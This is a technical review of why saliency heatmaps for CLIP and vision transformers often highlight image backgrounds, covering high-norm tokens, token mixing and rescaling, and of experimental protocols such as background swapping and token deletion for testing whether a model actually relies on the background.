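Good results on an ordinary classifier don't carry over to CLIP, even with the same architecture. On ImageNet images with object outlines, Grad-CAM put 56% of its heat on the object for a ViT-B/16 trained on labels, but only 32% for CLIP's ViT-B/16. The two studies used slightly different layers and different target scores, so CLIP's training may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a bright background on a CLIP heatmap may not mean the same thing as one on an ordinary ViT's heatmap.

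## Why a heatmap can fall on the background for reasons other than reliance

### Reversed maps in CLIP

On CLIP's vision transformers, Grad-CAM often gives the labelled object less heat than its surroundings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, measured this with a number they call the mean score contrast. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, average it over the object's pixels, and subtract its average over all the other pixels:

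$$C = \overline{M}_{\text{object}} - \overline{M}_{\text{background}}.$$

They average $C$ over the images in each class, then over the classes. A map that is fully bright on the object and dark everywhere else has a contrast of 100%, and a uniform map has a contrast of 0%. A negative value means the background is brighter than the object.

The table gives the contrast, in percent, for several kinds of map. The simplest is the similarity map, which shows the cosine between the text and each patch's final vector and uses no gradients.

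| Map and image encoder | ImageNet-S50 | PASCAL VOC 2012 | PASCAL Context | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ViT-B/16 | −11.05 | −14.51 | −14.68 | −18.91 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 1.30 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 1.89 |
| Similarity map, ViT-B/16 | −18.84 | −19.86 | −16.73 | −23.37 |
| Similarity map, ResNet-50 | −26.50 | −27.88 | −14.02 | −19.17 |
| GAME, ViT-B/16 | 6.77 | 6.76 | 3.95 | 7.99 |
| CLIP Surgery, ViT-B/16 | 36.50 | 41.64 | 34.32 | 35.43 |

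Grad-CAM is reversed on ViT-B/16 for all four datasets and roughly neutral on ResNet-50. But all the ViT-B/16 rows in the table describe the same trained model, and their contrast ranges from −23% to 42% depending on the heatmap method. Since a model's reliance on the background doesn't change with the method used to map it, the reversed Grad-CAM results alone don't show that the vision transformer relies on the background.

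PASCAL Context offers a further hint, because it has labels for scenery, such as grass and sky, as well as for objects. When the label is "grass", the grass counts as the object. If the maps were reversed because CLIP relies on scenery, these labels should have raised the average, but Grad-CAM's contrast is no higher there than on PASCAL VOC. (Li and colleagues don't report the scenery labels separately, so this is weak evidence.)

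Li and colleagues trace the reversal to self-attention. For each picture, they took the patch that best matched the text and checked where its attention went in the last layer. Much of it went to the object in only a few pictures. They attribute this to CLIP's training, which doesn't supervise individual patches, so the loss doesn't reward a patch for drawing content from patches that show the same thing. A lake patch can therefore end up with content from the bird, and vice versa.

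Their repair, part of a method called CLIP Surgery, computes the attention weights from the values alone:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s\,\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top})\,\mathbf{v} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \mathrm{softmax}(s\,\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^{\top})\,\mathbf{v}.$$

Patches that show similar things tend to have similar values, so with the new attention each patch draws mainly on itself and on patches like it. On PASCAL Context, changing only the last layer raised the similarity map's contrast from −16.73% to 29.13%. Changing several layers directly gave −7.73%, because each altered layer disturbed the next. Running the new attention on a separate path beside the unmodified network avoided this and gave 32.30%. Leaving the small two-layer networks out of the new path raised the contrast to 34.32%.

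CLIP still makes its predictions on the original path, so its recognition score on this dataset is 47.09% mean average precision both before and after the change in attention. The map went from clearly reversed to clearly on the object while the model's output didn't change, which is good evidence that the reversal doesn't measure reliance. The repaired map isn't evidence that CLIP uses only the object either, because it shows an attention pattern that plays no part in the prediction.

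Li and colleagues also found bright spots that have nothing to do with the label. When they gave CLIP an empty text, the map had much the same scattered spots as the maps for real labels. They attribute the spots to features that all labels share, and remove them by subtracting the average over labels, which adds about three points of contrast. The empty text is an easy check for Grad-CAM too. If a patch of lake is as bright for an empty text as for "a photo of a waterbird", its brightness is not evidence of a link between water and waterbirds.

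### The earlier pooling diagnosis

A year earlier, largely the same team had attributed the problem to a different part of the model. In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) replaced CLIP's image encoder with DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without labels or text. DINO's attention picks out objects much better than CLIP's, but the similarity map still fell on the background. They concluded that the cause was pooling, the step that combines the patches into one vector.

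To test this, they froze CLIP and trained two new linear layers on three million captioned images, once with each of three kinds of pooling. The contrast was −13.86% with CLIP's attention pooling, −4.11% with a plain average and 16.67% with max pooling, which takes the highest value of each channel. Their full method, ECLIP, which also uses DINO's attention to guide training, reached 26.16%.

The experiment shows that pooling matters, but the accompanying explanation is less convincing. For each of 512 channels, the researchers marked the patch whose value was closest to the pooled value. Compared with max pooling, attention pooling moved this mark between object and background in about 194 channels, a change they call semantic shift. But the patch closest to an average may have contributed very little to it. If a bird patch has the value 10 and a lake patch 0, the average is 5, and the closest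 patch may be a bit of shoreline.

The 2022 paper also reports results for an inverted similarity map, in which dark areas become bright. On ViT-B/16, the inverted map had an average contrast of 19.13%, well ahead of GAME's 6.53%, so the reversal is evidently systematic rather than noise. But an inverted map is useless for studying background reliance, because it assumes in advance that the bright areas should have been dark.

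### Do CLIP's Grad-CAM maps avoid the object or just miss it?

Unlike Li and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues give examples in which Grad-CAM on CLIP highlights the object, along with a lot of noise elsewhere. The two groups may have used different target layers. Zhao and colleagues used the output of block eleven, but Li and colleagues don't name their layer.

The two teams' results are closer than their descriptions suggest. Zhao and colleagues found 32% of Grad-CAM's heat on the object. In the 50-class set that Li and colleagues used, objects probably cover no more than about 28% of the picture on average. The 2022 paper picked the best-fitting mask from each similarity map, and the average overlap was only 28%, even though one option was to mark nearly the whole picture, which would give an overlap about equal to the object's share of it. If objects take up a similar share of the pictures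 in the larger dataset, Zhao and colleagues' maps put only slightly more heat on the object than a uniform map would. Both teams found that Grad-CAM reveals little about where the object is in CLIP, but they disagree about whether it does slightly better or slightly worse than a uniform map.

### High-norm tokens

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the patch tokens in DINOv2, a large vision transformer that succeeded DINO, have roughly ten times the norm (vector length) of the others. These tokens mostly sit on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as those in a stretch of plain background. They appear around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training.

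To find out what the tokens contain, the researchers trained simple linear models to extract information from one token at a time.

| Task | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the token's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Reconstruct the patch's pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Identify the ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Identify the species of bird (accuracy) | 18.6% | 84.9% |
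| Identify the model of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

High-norm tokens have lost much of the detail of their own patch, but they contain a lot of information about the whole picture. A single one identifies the species of bird almost as well as the class token does (91.3%). A patch of empty sky has no information about species, so a token there must have got it from the patches that show the bird.

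Darcet and colleagues infer that the model learns to identify patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens as working memory. To test this, they trained the models again with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image. The high-norm tokens disappeared from the image, and accuracy stayed about the same. For example, OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, had a zero-shot accuracy of 59.9% without registers and 60.1% with them.

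Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, got the same effect without retraining. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, they found that fewer than ten neurons in layer six seem to drive the high norms. By editing the activations of a small set of such neurons, they could move the high-norm tokens anywhere in the picture, even into the shape of a heart. Three of their experiments bear on heatmaps:

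- When they moved the high norms to an extra token outside the image, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%.
- When they switched the neurons off instead, accuracy fell by about 20%.
- When they moved the high norms onto misleading words written on an object, the words fooled the original CLIP in 7.5% of cases instead of 50.5%. Painting over the words worked equally well (7.6%).

The model needs these tokens, but not at any particular position, and it loses the image content at the positions where they form. A model can therefore use a token at a background position without using the scenery there. Grad-CAM cannot distinguish use of the token from use of the scenery, because it assigns the token's whole contribution to the patch where the token sits.

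High-norm tokens can affect Grad-CAM in two ways. If the map is made from a block's output, which isn't normalised, a token with ten times the usual norm can dominate it. The standard target layer comes after a normalisation, which makes the norms similar, but the class token still attends strongly to these tokens. Each patch's gradient contains its attention weight, and the channel weights are the average of these gradients, so they mostly reflect the few patches with the most attention.

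Still, high-norm tokens are too few to explain CLIP's reversed maps. At two percent, they would make up about four of 196 patches. If four background patches had the value 1 and every other patch had 0, the contrast would be about −3%, far from the −11% to −19% that Li and colleagues measured for Grad-CAM.

### Which models have them

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on more models. It confirmed the main result for OpenCLIP's Base model, where predictions of the ImageNet class were correct 69.5% of the time from a high-norm token and 59.2% from an ordinary one. The evidence that high-norm tokens lose local detail was less clear. They were much worse for reconstructing pixels, but for predicting a token's position they gave slightly higher accuracy (8.2% against 6.8%) and a larger average error.

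Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens only in the larger versions of DINOv2. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small models from other families, and OpenCLIP's Base model was affected at least as badly as its Huge model. In DINOv2's Large model, they found patches that attracted a lot of attention without having a high norm, so checking norms misses some of these patches.

Transformers that shrink their grid in stages behave differently. In Swin, high-norm tokens cluster on meaningful regions and are slightly better than ordinary tokens for reconstructing pixels. In PVT-v2, high-norm tokens encode position perfectly but are less accurate than ordinary tokens for identifying the class (63.5% against 69.3%). A bright background patch on a Swin or PVT heatmap therefore needs a different explanation, or at least separate evidence for the same one.

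### Object information at background positions

Self-attention mixes information across tokens at every position, and high-norm tokens are an extreme case of this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) writes the output of attention as a weighted sum with one term per patch, which can be read as local evidence from each patch only if each token still contains purely local information. *SAP-ViT* (2026) concludes that the location of an influential token in a late layer may not be the region that supplied its information.

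*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measured the mixing between tokens in a transformer for text. After the first layer, a median of 30.6% of a token's content came from its own input. This fell to 14.4% after layer six and 10.7% after the last layer. The original word could still often be identified from a token in the late layers, so mixing doesn't erase the local content entirely. Image models may mix more or less.

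Mixing between tokens can move a heatmap's peak onto the background, as an invented example shows. Suppose a picture has a bird patch with 2 units of evidence for "waterbird" and a water patch with none. In an early layer, the water token replaces half its content with the bird token's, which gives it 1 unit. In the last layer, the class token gives the water token an attention weight of 0.9 and the bird token 0.1. The water position then contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to the score, and the bird position contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. An accurate map of the last layer therefore peaks on the water, although all the evidence came from the bird.

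Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found this pattern in trained models. They scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its final token and the class token, then checked whether the highest-scoring patch was inside the object's bounding box. The top patch was inside the box in 42.7% of images for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels and 68.4% for a ResNet. For OpenCLIP, the figures were 39.8% for the vision transformer and 53.9% for the ResNet.

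They then removed patches from the input pictures. Removing the highest-scoring patches, up to 70% of the picture, didn't lower the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 and sometimes raised it by about a point. Removing the lowest-scoring 70% lowered it by up to 60%. The final tokens at many background positions closely resembled the class token, yet the model could classify the pictures without the pixels there.

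If mixing is the cause, restricting it should move the peak back into the box. Shi and colleagues trained a smaller vision transformer in which each patch could attend only to patches in its own small window, and the share of images with the peak inside the box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Registers removed the high norms, but the share for OpenCLIP fell from 39.8% to 37.6%. High norms therefore seem to be one effect of the mixing rather than its cause.

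These scores come from cosines between final tokens, not from Grad-CAM, and the two can differ widely. In the August 2026 benchmark, Grad-CAM at the standard layer of ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 models peaked inside the box in 93% of images. Because of mixing, a Grad-CAM map can peak away from the evidence, but how often it does depends on the model and the layer.

*Beyond Classification* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why training would produce this arrangement, based on a much simplified model with one linear attention layer and an average over patches. Object patches vary a lot from picture to picture, while background patches are nearly constant, which makes them a stable place to collect information. The paper concludes that training on whole-image labels easily leads the model to collect information there. It assumes that the background has no information about the label,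 so in this model background positions become important without any spurious correlation in the data.

### What rescaling does to weak and uneven maps

Software usually rescales each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, so a trivial difference can look like a strong preference. Suppose the cosine similarity with the text "waterbird" is 0.21 on every lake patch and 0.20 on every bird patch. After rescaling, the lake patches get 1 and the bird patches get 0, the same as if the original values had been 0.9 and 0.1.

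The mean score contrast has the same weakness, because Li and colleagues compute it from rescaled maps. In this example it would be −100%. A contrast of −15% therefore shows that the background tends to be brighter, but not how large a contribution to the model's score that brightness represents.

A single extreme patch causes the opposite problem. Suppose a plain patch of sky has the value 10, the bird 2 and everything else 1. Rescaling gives the sky patch 1, the bird 0.11 and everything else 0. The bird is then almost invisible, although its original value was twice that of its surroundings. Without the sky patch, the bird would get 1. Baxevanakis and colleagues note the same effect in maps of attention and token norms, where a few extreme tokens leave the other patches too faint to see.

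The remedy is to report the range of values before rescaling and to use one scale for all the maps in a comparison. It also helps to draw the map a second time with the few highest patch values capped.

### The case that some of the background weight is real

Even when these mechanisms affect the heatmap, the model may also use the scenery, and CLIP's training on captions makes this plausible. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, their own method highlights the cowboy, the horses and the desert when CLIP matches a photograph with its caption, and the desert is a good reason for the match. Cut-and-paste experiments on ImageNet showed that image classifiers in general lose accuracy when the background is swapped.

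The repairs are also based on the assumption that a heatmap should highlight the object. Mean score contrast tests localisation, so a method tuned for it could hide a model's real use of the background.

Shi and colleagues describe the behaviour they found as a shortcut through the background, but the model's shortcut is through the tokens at those positions, not the scenery itself. They cite the removal of high-scoring patches as support, yet that result is evidence against reliance on the scenery, because removing those pixels should have hurt performance if the model needed them. Their window experiment is more ambiguous. Restricting attention lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%, which might mean that distant context helps, or only that the model could no longer combine distant parts of the object.

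The removal experiment measures average accuracy, so it could miss a minority of pictures in which the background decides the label. It also leaves some background in place, and a small strip of lake may be enough to decide the label.

To separate the two readings, one has to change the picture. Take the model from the mixing example and call it the storing model. Compare it with a scenery model that doesn't mix its tokens and has learned that water itself is worth 1 unit of evidence. With the same attention weights, both give 0.9 to the water position and 0.2 to the bird, so their heatmaps are identical. Their scores differ once the picture changes, if the attention weights stay fixed:

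| Picture | Storing model | Scenery model |
|---|---|---|
| Bird on water | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Same bird on sand | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Water without the bird | 0 | 0.9 |

Replacing the scenery tests whether its content matters, and erasing the bird tests whether the token at the water position held only information about the bird. A real token can hold information about both the water and the bird, so the size of the change matters more than whether there is one.

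If high-norm tokens are the suspected cause, one can also move them to a register and redraw the map. If the bright patch disappears and the score stays the same, the model was using that patch for storage. If the patch stays bright, the cause could still be reliance on the background or the ordinary mixing of information between tokens, which registers don't remove.

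## Testing background reliance by scoring the heatmap and changing the image

A bright background on a heatmap is a reason to suspect that the model relies on the background, but it can have other causes. To test for reliance, researchers measure how much of the heat falls outside the object, then change the background and check whether the model's output changes.

### Scoring a heatmap against a foreground mask

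A foreground mask marks which patches belong to the labelled object. The simplest score that uses such a mask is the background's share of the heatmap: the sum of the heatmap's values on background patches divided by the sum over all patches.

Suppose an object covers 49 of the 196 patches in a ViT-B/16 and gets 60% of the mass. The other 40% lies on the background, which sounds like a lot. But the background covers 147 patches, so a uniform map would put 75% of its mass there. Dividing each share by the number of patches gives

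$$\frac{0.60/49}{0.40/147} = 4.5,$$

so the object has 4.5 times as much mass per patch as the background. If the object covered 147 patches and still got 60% of the mass, the ratio would be 0.5, and the background would be twice as bright per patch as the object. A background share of 40% means little until one knows the object's size. (Mean score contrast also compares averages per pixel, but it depends on how the software rescales the map.)

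The ratio is best computed on the 14 by 14 grid, because enlarging the map spreads heat across the object's outline. Some patches contain both bird and water, and one can either leave them out or split their heat between the two in proportion to area.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which uses only the brightest point of the heatmap and counts a hit if that point falls on the labelled object. A common version, which *There and Back Again* (2020) describes, allows a margin of 15 pixels. That is nearly the width of a ViT-B/16 patch, so a peak on the patch of water next to the bird can count as a hit. Object size also affects the score, since a random point hits an object covering 49 of the 196 patches a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore provide a harder set of images, in which the object covers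 less than 25% of the image and at least one other kind of object is present.

Researchers also mark the brightest region of the map and measure its overlap with the object and with the background, dividing the shared area by the combined area in each case. This only partly corrects for size, and the result depends on the threshold for "bright". If the object covers 49 of the 196 patches and the whole map counts as bright, the overlap is 25% with the object and 75% with the background, although the bright region covers both completely. If only eight patches count as bright, two on the object and six on the background, the overlaps are 3.6% and 4.0%.

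All these scores assume that the heatmap should highlight the object. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that misses in the pointing game may be the most informative cases, since they can show that a classifier uses the background. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends pairing the pointing game with a test of whether the highlighted regions matter to the classifier. A map that fails the pointing game but passes the other test may highlight a cue that works for the model but that people wouldn't expect.

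### Swapping the background

Xiao and colleagues built a benchmark from ImageNet that contains several versions of each picture. In some, the object is on a black background or on one from another picture, and in others only the background remains. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all of ImageNet and one on the benchmark's nine broad classes.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
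|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The models' accuracy is 6.0 and 14.3 points lower on random backgrounds than on own-class backgrounds, which suggests that they rely on the background to different degrees. This comparison controls for the effects of cutting and pasting. Measuring from the original pictures does not, and it gives nearly equal losses of 19.9 and 20.7 points.

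To check this measure, Xiao and colleagues trained a model on pictures with random backgrounds, which gave no information about the label. The gap between own-class and random backgrounds almost disappeared.

Background-only pictures are harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues filled the space left by the object with a tiled strip of the picture's own background. They avoided inpainting models, which generate plausible content for a gap, because these may have learned the same correlations and fill a hole in a flower with an insect. The size of the filled box still provides some information about the object. A model trained only on objects against black got about 23% of the background-only pictures right, compared with 11% for guessing. The ImageNet model's 17.8% could therefore come partly from the size of the box.

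The choice of new background also matters. One insect background made the nine-class ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects, while most insect backgrounds had a much smaller effect. A test that uses one new background per object can easily miss a strong dependence on background.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, graded backgrounds on a scale instead of sorting them into matching and mismatched. They measured the distance between two ImageNet classes by how much classifiers' final weights for them differ. They pasted objects onto 260 backgrounds and tested 35 models on 953,862 pictures. Accuracy fell steadily as the object's class became more distant from the background's original class. It was 9 to 19 points lower for the farthest classes than for the nearest, depending on the model.

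Such a decline could be an artefact, such as if objects from distant classes were smaller or harder to recognise. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 properties of the pasted objects, including size, position and outline, and none had a correlation with distance above 0.027. The difficulty of individual cutouts mattered more. After the researchers adjusted for it, along with placement, size and the difficulty of each background, the average decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points. About a third of the raw effect therefore seems to come from these other differences, so a careful test puts the same object on every background. On a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes such as rooms or roads, accuracy rose with distance.

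### Why blacked-out regions mislead

When the background is removed instead of replaced, the blacked-out patches can change the output by themselves, as they do in deletion tests. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this effect missingness bias. When they blacked out random patches covering half of each picture, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton".

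The ResNet's label also changed quickly when the least important patches were removed first, which suggests that the black squares affected the label more than the loss of content did. This creates false positives in a study of backgrounds. If blacking out the lake changes the label from "waterbird" to "crossword puzzle", the model may never have used the lake to identify the bird.

Other fillings don't solve the problem. Average colours and random colours had much the same effect as black. Blurring caused less bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise completely blurred pictures, so a blurred lake may still work as a cue. The bias also affects explanations from LIME, which scores regions by switching them on and off. For a ResNet-50, LIME's maps changed with the filling colour, and maps for different colours agreed only slightly better than random maps.

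A vision transformer can omit patches entirely, because its attention layers accept any number of tokens. To remove a region, the software first adds a position vector to every token, then deletes the tokens for that region and runs the rest through the attention layers.

A small vision transformer, ViT-S, usually kept its original label under this procedure, even with large parts of the picture missing. When the label did change, the new one tended to be related to the old one. Blacking out patches did much less damage to ViT-S than to the ResNet, and deleting tokens did even less. Jain and colleagues then trained new models on pictures with half the patches missing. This greatly reduced the ResNet's bias but hardly changed the transformer's behaviour, so missing tokens apparently weren't a problem for it to begin with.

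The lake's tokens have to be deleted before the first attention layer, because attention spreads information about the lake to other tokens. Blocking all attention to the lake's tokens in every layer has the same effect as deleting them at the start.

Deleting tokens still has limits. Jain and colleagues delete a whole token if any part of its patch is in the region to be removed, so deleting the lake also removes some of the bird's edge. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so a model could in principle use the shape of the gap as a clue to the object, much as it can use the size of a filled box.

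### Removing one token at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use token deletion to look for background reliance in single images. They delete each of the 196 patch tokens in turn and record how far the probability of the true class falls:

$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the probability for the full picture and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ the probability without token $k$. The 196 values form a heatmap that needs no gradients.

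Two indices compare this heatmap with the object's bounding box. The average index is the mean value outside the box divided by the mean value inside, and the maximum index is the same ratio using the largest values. Kang and colleagues treat a value above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation, although they acknowledge that, strictly speaking, it shows only that the model relies on something outside the box.

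They applied the method to three ViT-B/16 models trained in different ways. On pictures that all three classified correctly, the average index was 0.54 for the model trained on labels, 0.33 for DINO and 0.61 for MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches. Tokens on the object therefore mattered more on average in all three models, but how much more depended on the training method.

The evidence on errors is mixed. The label-trained model's maximum index was higher on pictures that at least one model got wrong than on correctly classified pictures (0.94 against 0.64), but its average index was slightly lower (0.51 against 0.54).

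The average index corrects for object size, but the maximum index does not. If all 196 heatmap values were random, the largest would fall outside an object covering 20 tokens about 90% of the time. Kang and colleagues found that the maximum index was highest for small objects and concluded that it is better at detecting spurious correlations when objects are small, but chance could explain part of this pattern.

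Among correctly classified pictures, the classes with the highest maximum index were "ping-pong ball", "puck" and "space bar". A ping-pong ball may occupy a single patch, so the model probably relies on the rest of the scene. The box around a space bar leaves out the other keys, but those are hardly a spurious cue. Inspecting the high-scoring pictures also revealed watermarks, which are a much clearer example of a spurious cue.

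Grad-CAM was a poor substitute for token deletion. When Kang and colleagues computed their indices from Grad-CAM heatmaps, the correlation with the original indices on correctly classified pictures was between 0.01 and 0.08 for the average index and between 0.20 and 0.33 for the maximum index. They also masked the 20 highest-ranked tokens for the label-trained model, which lowered its confidence by 0.11 with Grad-CAM's ranking and by 0.20 with their own method's. The masking test favours their method, which chooses tokens by removing them, but this doesn't affect the low correlations.

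Removing one token at a time can miss reliance on a large, uniform background. If a lake covers 100 patches that all provide the same cue, removing one leaves 99 that still provide it. Every lake patch could then have a value near zero even if the model would fail without the lake.

### Removing a cluster of patches with CCI

Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI) avoids this problem by removing similar patches together. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, designed it for CLIP. It works as follows:

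1. Run CLIP on the picture and compute the cosine similarity $s$ between the image and the label's text.
2. Sort the patch tokens into $K$ clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors. The published examples use seven clusters.
3. Choose a cluster and set the attention scores of its patches to minus infinity before the softmax, in every layer and head. The softmax turns these scores into weights of zero, so no token can draw on the cluster.
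4. Run CLIP again, compute the new similarity $s_k$, and record the fall $\Delta s_k = s - s_k$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every cluster. Divide each fall by the sum of all the falls, and give the result to every patch in that cluster.

CCI can therefore remove a whole lake without adding artificial pixels, and seven clusters need only eight runs of the model.

In an invented example, an image's similarity with "waterbird" is 0.30. Blocking a bird cluster of 49 patches lowers it to 0.24, and blocking a water cluster of 147 patches lowers it to 0.26. The falls are 0.06 and 0.04, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the bird matters more than the water. But each of the 147 water patches gets a value of 0.4, so the water has two thirds of the heatmap's mass. Because the background's share of mass would be misleading here, the report should give the falls themselves. This also avoids a problem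 with the division in step 5. Blocking a cluster can raise the similarity, which counts as a negative fall, and if positive and negative falls nearly cancel, dividing by their sum produces enormous weights.

Agarwal and colleagues tested CCI on ImageNet with CLIP's ViT-B/16, using the same deletion and insertion tests as the Grad-ECLIP study.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
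|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.3417 | 0.2682 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.2464 | 0.3838 |
| CCI | 0.1809 | 0.4175 |

CCI's deletion score is little more than half of Grad-CAM's, so the pixels CCI ranks highest matter much more to CLIP's accuracy than those Grad-CAM ranks highest. The test suits CCI because CCI builds its map by removing regions. The older methods' scores match those in the Grad-ECLIP study, so Agarwal and colleagues probably took them from there. Small differences in procedure could therefore affect the comparison. Still, the gap between CCI and Grad-CAM is large, and the order was the same for matching COCO images with captions.

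Agarwal and colleagues also use CCI to estimate how many of CLIP's errors the background causes. For each error, they compute the CCI map for the wrong label CLIP chose. They get the foreground mask from GroundedSAM, which outlines objects named in a text prompt. They measure how much the map overlaps with the foreground and with the background, and call the error background-driven if the overlap with the background is larger.

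The masks are good, with an average overlap of 93% with the dataset's own masks on 12,419 ImageNet pictures. The verdict is weaker because it rests on a heatmap and an overlap rule. CCI blocks clusters to draw the map, but Agarwal and colleagues don't check whether removing the background corrects the error. They also don't state a threshold for the overlap, and if much of the map counts as bright, a small object makes the background verdict more likely.

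The map also explains only the similarity to the wrong label. A patch of grass that raises the similarity to "croquet ball" and to the true label equally may be bright on the map for "croquet ball", but removing it would not correct the error.

Finally, the GroundedSAM prompt covers all foreground objects as well as the named class. An error caused by a nearby bucket therefore counts as foreground-driven, even though the bucket is part of the surroundings for the purpose of studying spurious correlations. A more direct test would delete the background tokens and check whether CLIP then chooses the true label.

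### A protocol for testing a suspicious heatmap

The following steps combine the heatmap score with a change of background.

1. Fix the layer, the target score, the prompt and the list of labels before looking at any heatmaps. If the question is why the model prefers "waterbird" to "landbird", use the difference between the two labels' scores, both for the heatmap and for the background test.
2. Draw a random sample of pictures from the class, and get a foreground mask for each. Leave out pictures that the object nearly fills. (Kang and colleagues excluded 11,221 ImageNet pictures because the box covered more than 160 of the 196 tokens.)
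3. Compute the heatmap's mass per patch on the object and on the background. Do the same for an empty text and for control labels that have nothing to do with the scene, such as "a photo of a piano", to find heat that isn't specific to waterbirds.
4. Paste each object, at the same size and position, onto several backgrounds from its own class and several from other classes. Record the target score, the predicted label and the control labels' scores each time.
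5. For each object, subtract the average target score on other-class backgrounds from the average on own-class backgrounds. Then average the differences over all objects.
6. If the model is a transformer, also delete the background tokens. This checks the result without any pasting.

The sample needs to be fairly large. If 12 of 200 objects lose the correct label only on other-class backgrounds, the rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 10%. If 1 of 20 objects does, the interval is about 1% to 24%. The sample size should be the number of objects, not the number of pasted pictures, because ten pictures of the same duck are not ten independent tests.

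### Combining the heatmap with the background test

In the table below, a heatmap is "on the background" if it has more mass per patch on the background than on the object. The output "changes" if the target score differs between own-class and other-class backgrounds.

| | Output changes when the background changes | Output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap on the background | Supports background reliance for this label and target score. Whether the cue is a spurious correlation depends on the training data. | Supports another cause for the heat, such as gradient averaging or information about the object stored at background positions. The model may still use a feature that all the tested backgrounds share. |
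| Heatmap on the object | Supports background reliance that the heatmap missed, for instance because the ReLU removed negative values. | Gives no sign of reliance on the backgrounds tested. Others could still have an effect. |

When the heatmap and the background test disagree, the background test is the better evidence, because background reliance means the output changes with the background. The heatmap still helps in choosing which part of the scene to change next.

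Bersch and colleagues found that in the last layer of ViT-B/16, for some pictures it misclassified after a change of background, many patch tokens pointed to the correct class while the class token moved away from it. They have not established what causes this. A map built from those patch tokens would highlight the object even though the prediction was wrong, which is how the lower-left cell can arise.

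Two tests that both change the input can still disagree about a single picture. Kang and colleagues compared their indices with a test that adds noise to either the object or its surroundings, using 4,375 pictures from 20 classes. The results were opposite on whether the object or its surroundings mattered more for 20.5% to 40.5% of the pictures, depending on the model and the index. A claim about one picture therefore needs support from more than one kind of change, such as swapping the background and deleting its tokens.

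## Whether heatmaps expose background cues planted in training data

When researchers swap an image's background, they are testing for a cue that someone already suspects. Much of the appeal of heatmaps is that they might reveal a cue nobody had thought of. Researchers can check whether heatmaps do this by planting a cue in the training data, confirming that the model relies on it, and then seeing whether the heatmaps expose it.

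### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known example comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They trained a classifier on only 20 pictures to tell wolves from huskies, choosing pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers planted this flaw to see whether people would notice it.

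Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were on pictures of a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures.

| | Before the explanations | After |
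|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but snow is easy to see, both mistakes suggested the model relied on it, and the students' training had prepared them to think about such cues. Twelve of them named snow from the predictions alone. No comparison group answered twice without explanations, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the improvement.

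### Doctors, nurses and melanomas

In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues found a bias that nobody had planted in a classifier of doctors and nurses. Its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which led the researchers to a gender imbalance in the training pictures. A routine accuracy check would have missed the problem because the classifier did well on other pictures from the same search engine. Test accuracy improved after the researchers rebalanced the training set. They kept the number of pictures per class the same, so the improvement didn't come from having more pictures.

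Grad-CAM succeeded here, but the maps weren't the only clue. The network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors, so someone reading through its mistakes might have guessed the problem. A face highlighted in a heatmap also doesn't show which property of the face matters, so the researchers had to come up with gender as the explanation.

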